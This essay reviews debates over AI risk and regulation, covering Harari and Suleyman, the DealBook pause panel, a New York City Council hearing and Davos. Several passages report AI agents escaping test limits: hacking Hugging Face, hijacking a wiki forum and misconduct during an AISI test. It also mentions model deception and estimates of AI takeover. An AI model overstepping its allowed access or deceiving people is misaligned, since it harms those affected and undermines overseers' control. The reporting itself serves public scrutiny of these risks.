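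The scenario could happen even with an obedient AI that isn't hostile, as long as the system can do things its regulators can't follow. But Harari's account of the financial crisis is too simple. In 2000 the US Congress chose to exempt most privately traded derivatives from regulation, including the credit default swaps that made the crisis worse, so lobbying and ideology mattered as well as ignorance. Governments could also refuse to allow products that nobody can explain. Suleyman might have said so, but Minton Beddoes joked about jumping off a cliff and returned to geopolitics.

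Harari had signed the call for a pause in March, but he didn't repeat it in London. He distrusted rigid rules and wanted new institutions that could understand AI and react quickly. They would need talent, money, technology, public trust and independence from the companies. At the time, he said, only the developers understood what was happening. He didn't know whether people could create such institutions. The next day, at the CogX festival, he suggested taxing major AI investments to pay for them, as Taylor reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (2023).

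AISI is a small version of what he had in mind, and its record is mixed. It has the expertise to test leading models, and it contained the July incident within about an hour of finding it. But the misconduct had started three days earlier, and AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as the models improved.

The EU has gone further, at least in legislation. On stage, Suleyman praised its draft AI Act for setting rules according to use, such as health care or facial recognition. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses, which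 are closest to what Suleyman praised, to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Suleyman had told Axios in 2023 that the thinking behind export controls could also apply at home.

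So governments have acquired real power over AI companies, faster than Harari feared. But that power doesn't bring public trust, because outsiders can't judge an institution that works in secret. In November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

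### Can builders hold back?

By the end, the two men agreed that AI had large risks and enormous benefits, and that it needed some regulation and independent scrutiny. They still disagreed about how much to rely on the people building it.

Suleyman thought the leading companies were already being cautious. He said he would give a trusted, impartial panel of experts "complete access" to Inflection, and that he knew many other companies would do the same. Asked why he carried on, he pointed to Pi, Inflection's chatbot, which he said resisted every known trick for bypassing its safeguards. On the podcast he added that AI would advance with or without him, and promised to step back from autonomy and self-improvement when that became necessary.

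Suleyman's own career is evidence against relying on such promises. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to set up outside oversight. He said of oversight, "Naturally, power doesn't want that". Google's nine-member independent ethics board collapsed within a week of its announcement after a row over one member. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost interest in a plan to give DeepMind a legal duty to consider the wider public.

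Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI substantial access by letting it test their models with safeguards off. But in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Access is not complete if a company can skip a test when it likes.

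OpenAI's published cases resemble the sharing of accident data that Suleyman wanted to copy from aviation. But Forlini found that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical". According to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026), OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents hijacked a German wiki forum, and the public learned of it from Reuters. Airlines are required to report crashes, and the comparison won't hold until AI companies have the same obligation.

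Minton Beddoes ended by asking Harari whether Suleyman should carry on. Harari didn't say yes or no. He called current AI an amoeba that might become a T. rex in 20 years, and said people would be all right if they matched every dollar and minute spent on AI with another spent on developing human minds. He saw no sign of that happening. The idea was appealing but vague, since he didn't explain what the money would buy or how wiser people would restrain a company that wanted to go faster.

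## Panels and hearings: several speakers and no vote

On 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks proposed an indefinite stop to AI companies' largest training runs, a much blunter restraint than Harari's matching dollars. He spoke on a panel about AGI at The New York Times' DealBook Summit in New York. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which hosted the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. The moderator, Michael Barbaro, said Hendrycks had also advised several AI companies on safety until a few hours earlier.

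The panel also included Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind; Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation; and Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, arrived with 18 minutes left.

### The case for an indefinite pause

Hendrycks's argument was largely political. He had favoured narrow technical rules, but said the companies had blocked them for years, so he now wanted "a more blunt intervention", as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). One such rule was SB 1047, a California bill that his centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

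Hendrycks thought the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. He may be right about the mood, but companies that fought a bill about safety plans have far more reason to fight one that would stop their main work.

His pause would leave much of the industry running. He exempted narrow models, such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Labs could keep selling access to their existing models. In the meantime, they could make those models more reliable, close the loopholes that let people bypass safeguards, and help patch critical infrastructure.

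These exceptions partly address the complaint that a pause would deprive people of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks added that the leading labs, apart from Google, put few people on health care anyway, because their revenue comes from coding. He said some of them have only one person or no one on health care.

The exceptions also create a problem, because a lab could spend the pause buying chips and using existing models to help find better training methods. It could then make a very large jump on the day the pause ended.

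### Would it take a surveillance state?

Hodak objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for the next few years. The largest training runs need enormous data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies make. Governments could inspect the sites and track the chips without watching everybody who owns a computer.

Enforcing a pause would get harder with time. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, and inspectors would have to watch many more buildings. Hodak's objection is therefore fairly weak against a short pause and much stronger against the indefinite one that Hendrycks wants.

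The argument has changed since the call for a six-month pause in 2023. LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng were highly sceptical of that proposal, largely because they doubted the danger. According to a LessWrong post, *ng and lecun on the 6 month pause transcript*, LeCun thought it very unlikely that people could build superintelligent systems yet fail to give them good objectives. Hodak's point would hold even if Hendrycks were completely right about the danger. Hodak also said that today's models already count as AGI. If so, a pause is too late to prevent AGI, though it could still delay superintelligence.

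Ibrahim had the most at stake, since the pause would stop her company from training its next large model. She had already said publicly in August that the odds of human extinction from AI were "not zero", according to Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer signed a statement* (2026). Tegmark argued almost exactly the same thing in Toronto. But a nonzero risk doesn't settle whether to pause, because someone can accept a small risk of extinction and still think the benefits justify carrying on. It would help to know how high the odds would have to be before Google DeepMind stopped.

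### The lab leaders' own plans

By the time of the panel, several lab leaders wanted to slow AI development too. Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown in September, as Huo reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

Amodei set out his version in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside the labs, and lets the government block risky training. A lab with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

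He opposes a general pause. In December he said the United States should pause only if China does too, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought the chances of that were "very low" but added that "we should try".

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, goes further. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

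| Who | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | The largest training runs, except for narrow models | Indefinitely |
| Amodei | Training that the government blocks as too risky | Not fixed |
| Amodei | Using a much stronger model to build the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Altman and Brockman | Going above an agreed level of intelligence | Until the safeguards for the next level exist |
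| Christiano | Progress in algorithms | Until labs can prevent theft |

Amodei and Christiano both worry about China but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Amodei sees a rival that keeps going as a reason not to stop alone. Christiano fears that China could steal a superintelligence while the labs were still building it, and that the labs would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. If he is right, racing ahead doesn't secure a lead, because China gets the superintelligence anyway.

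Christiano's pause would be the hardest of these to police. A large training run needs a building that inspectors can visit, but a better algorithm may start as an idea and a small experiment. So Hodak's objection applies more to Christiano than to Hendrycks.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge is plausible for the parts of the plan that cost every company about the same, such as risk assessments and outside tests, because a large lab can easily afford them and a start-up may not be able to.

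Wanting protection from competitors doesn't explain the rest of the proposal well, because a company that wanted only that would probably ask for something less risky to itself. The waiting period would most hold back whichever company was ahead, which could well be Anthropic. Amodei also wants to give the government power to block training, months after the same administration forced his company to withdraw its two best models.

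Other critics, including experts and former government evaluators, told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own safety measures, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A law with independent evaluators would partly address that complaint if the companies didn't write it.

### The New York hearing

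On 5 October 2026, six weeks before the DealBook panel, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety, with 10 bills to consider. All 51 members formed the committee, for the first time since 2022. They questioned policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and heard from three researchers who had left the labs.

The former researchers were very worried. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and left Anthropic in September, thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" (Stan, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, 2026). He said the labs still behaved like start-ups, moving fast and fixing things later, and that AI now wrote most of their code, which staff no longer checked very carefully.

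Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said the labs were poor at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse. He feared that their safety fixes would be "duct tape that will fall off later". He gave the example of an internal OpenAI test in which agents reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. He said OpenAI took days to find out. This incident is much better evidence than a forecast because it happened and others can check it.

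Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". He also told the council how he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. He sent Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, and Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Policy staff represented Google, so the council could not hear Hassabis's account from him directly.

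The companies' staff could not put a number on the worst-case risk. The researchers did, but their numbers were personal judgements, because there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to work out a rate. AI developers also have nothing comparable to the data aircraft makers use. Engineers know roughly how often each aircraft part fails, so the makers can show regulators that a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

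Still, "we can't say" is a weak answer from companies that describe the risk in other ways. Anthropic had called the current risk from its misaligned models low, while Hubinger, its head of alignment, put the chance of extinction above 10%. The two statements may be compatible, since Hubinger's estimate isn't limited to present models. But a council member could fairly ask how low the current risk is and whether it would stay low for the next model.

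It might be better to ask a company what test result would make it stop training a model, and who has the authority to stop it, than to ask for a probability. The company should be able to answer, and outsiders could check the answer later.

The council also had trouble getting everyone to attend. It had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, who both testified remotely, while Coxon came voluntarily. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI ignored its subpoena. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court. That takes time, so a company willing to accept bad publicity can miss the hearing.

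### Davos without a critic

Amodei and Hassabis appeared voluntarily at Davos on 20 January 2026. They talked for 30 minutes, with Minton Beddoes as moderator, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

She began with timelines. Amodei had predicted in Paris a year earlier that by 2026 or 2027 a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields, and he still thought the prediction wouldn't be far off. He expected AI to speed up its own development by writing code and doing research. He said models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work.

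Hassabis thought this loop would close more easily in coding and mathematics, where a system can quickly check its answers. A chemist may need an experiment to find out whether a prediction is right. He also thought AI still could not come up with a good question or theory.

Amodei's forecast about coding has been fairly accurate. Less than nine months later, Coxon told the New York council that AI wrote most of the labs' code. But Coxon's remark about careless checking suggests that people may be handing over the work before the models can do all of it reliably.

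Minton Beddoes also questioned both men about the finances of independent labs, jobs, a popular backlash, China and malign AI. She pointed out that economists could see no clear effect of AI on the labour market. Amodei then repeated his warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He agreed that there had been no effect when he first gave the warning, but thought the beginnings of one were now visible in software.

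Hassabis said a slightly slower pace of AI development might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline and asked why they couldn't slow down to match it. "Well, you could just slow down," Minton Beddoes said. Amodei replied that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

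His solution was to stop selling advanced chips to China. He compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Without them, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out", according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

Minton Beddoes then asked Amodei what he made of the US government's reasons for selling the chips. A critic might have pressed him on his previous remark, which left out OpenAI, Meta and Musk's company, none of which was on stage. He also didn't say what the two labs would agree to or how anyone would verify it. His November plan would make the waiting period a legal duty, which looks like a partial admission that the labs can't work it out alone.

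The chip policy also conflicts somewhat with the pause Amodei later said was worth trying for. Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, but in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) they agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. Amodei could reply that China will bargain more seriously when it is behind, though neither view has been tested much.

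On malign AI, Minton Beddoes pointed out that models had proved capable of deception in the past year. Amodei answered that Anthropic documents such behaviour and tries to address it by studying what happens inside the models. He rejected the view that disaster is the most likely outcome. Hassabis called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", but he had just said they might not have the time.

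Bengio and Harari, two of the best-known critics from the 2023 debates, were both in Davos, but the organisers put them on a different stage. Besides his own session, Harari joined a panel with Bengio and the AI researchers Yejin Choi and Eric Xing, arriving late because it clashed with President Macron's event, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*. Minton Beddoes had about two minutes left when she asked the audience for a question.

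### Rating the disagreement first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky is one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of superintelligence. Irving worked at several AI labs and at AISI, and is now chief scientist at Resolution.

They had no motion to debate. Yudkowsky suggested that they take turns stating beliefs they thought the other might reject. The listener would hold his hand near the floor if he disagreed very little and high in the air if he disagreed a lot. They would survey the whole field this way before discussing anything in depth, as gustaf, a LessWrong user, records in *Transcript* (2026).

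Yudkowsky began by claiming that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence. Irving held his hand at one height, then corrected himself and signalled strong disagreement.

A few minutes of this might have saved much time in Toronto, where the teams often talked past each other. The height of a hand is a crude measure, and two people may use the scale differently. The method also requires speakers to state their own beliefs plainly, which is easier for a former lab researcher than for an executive who has to defend a company's position.
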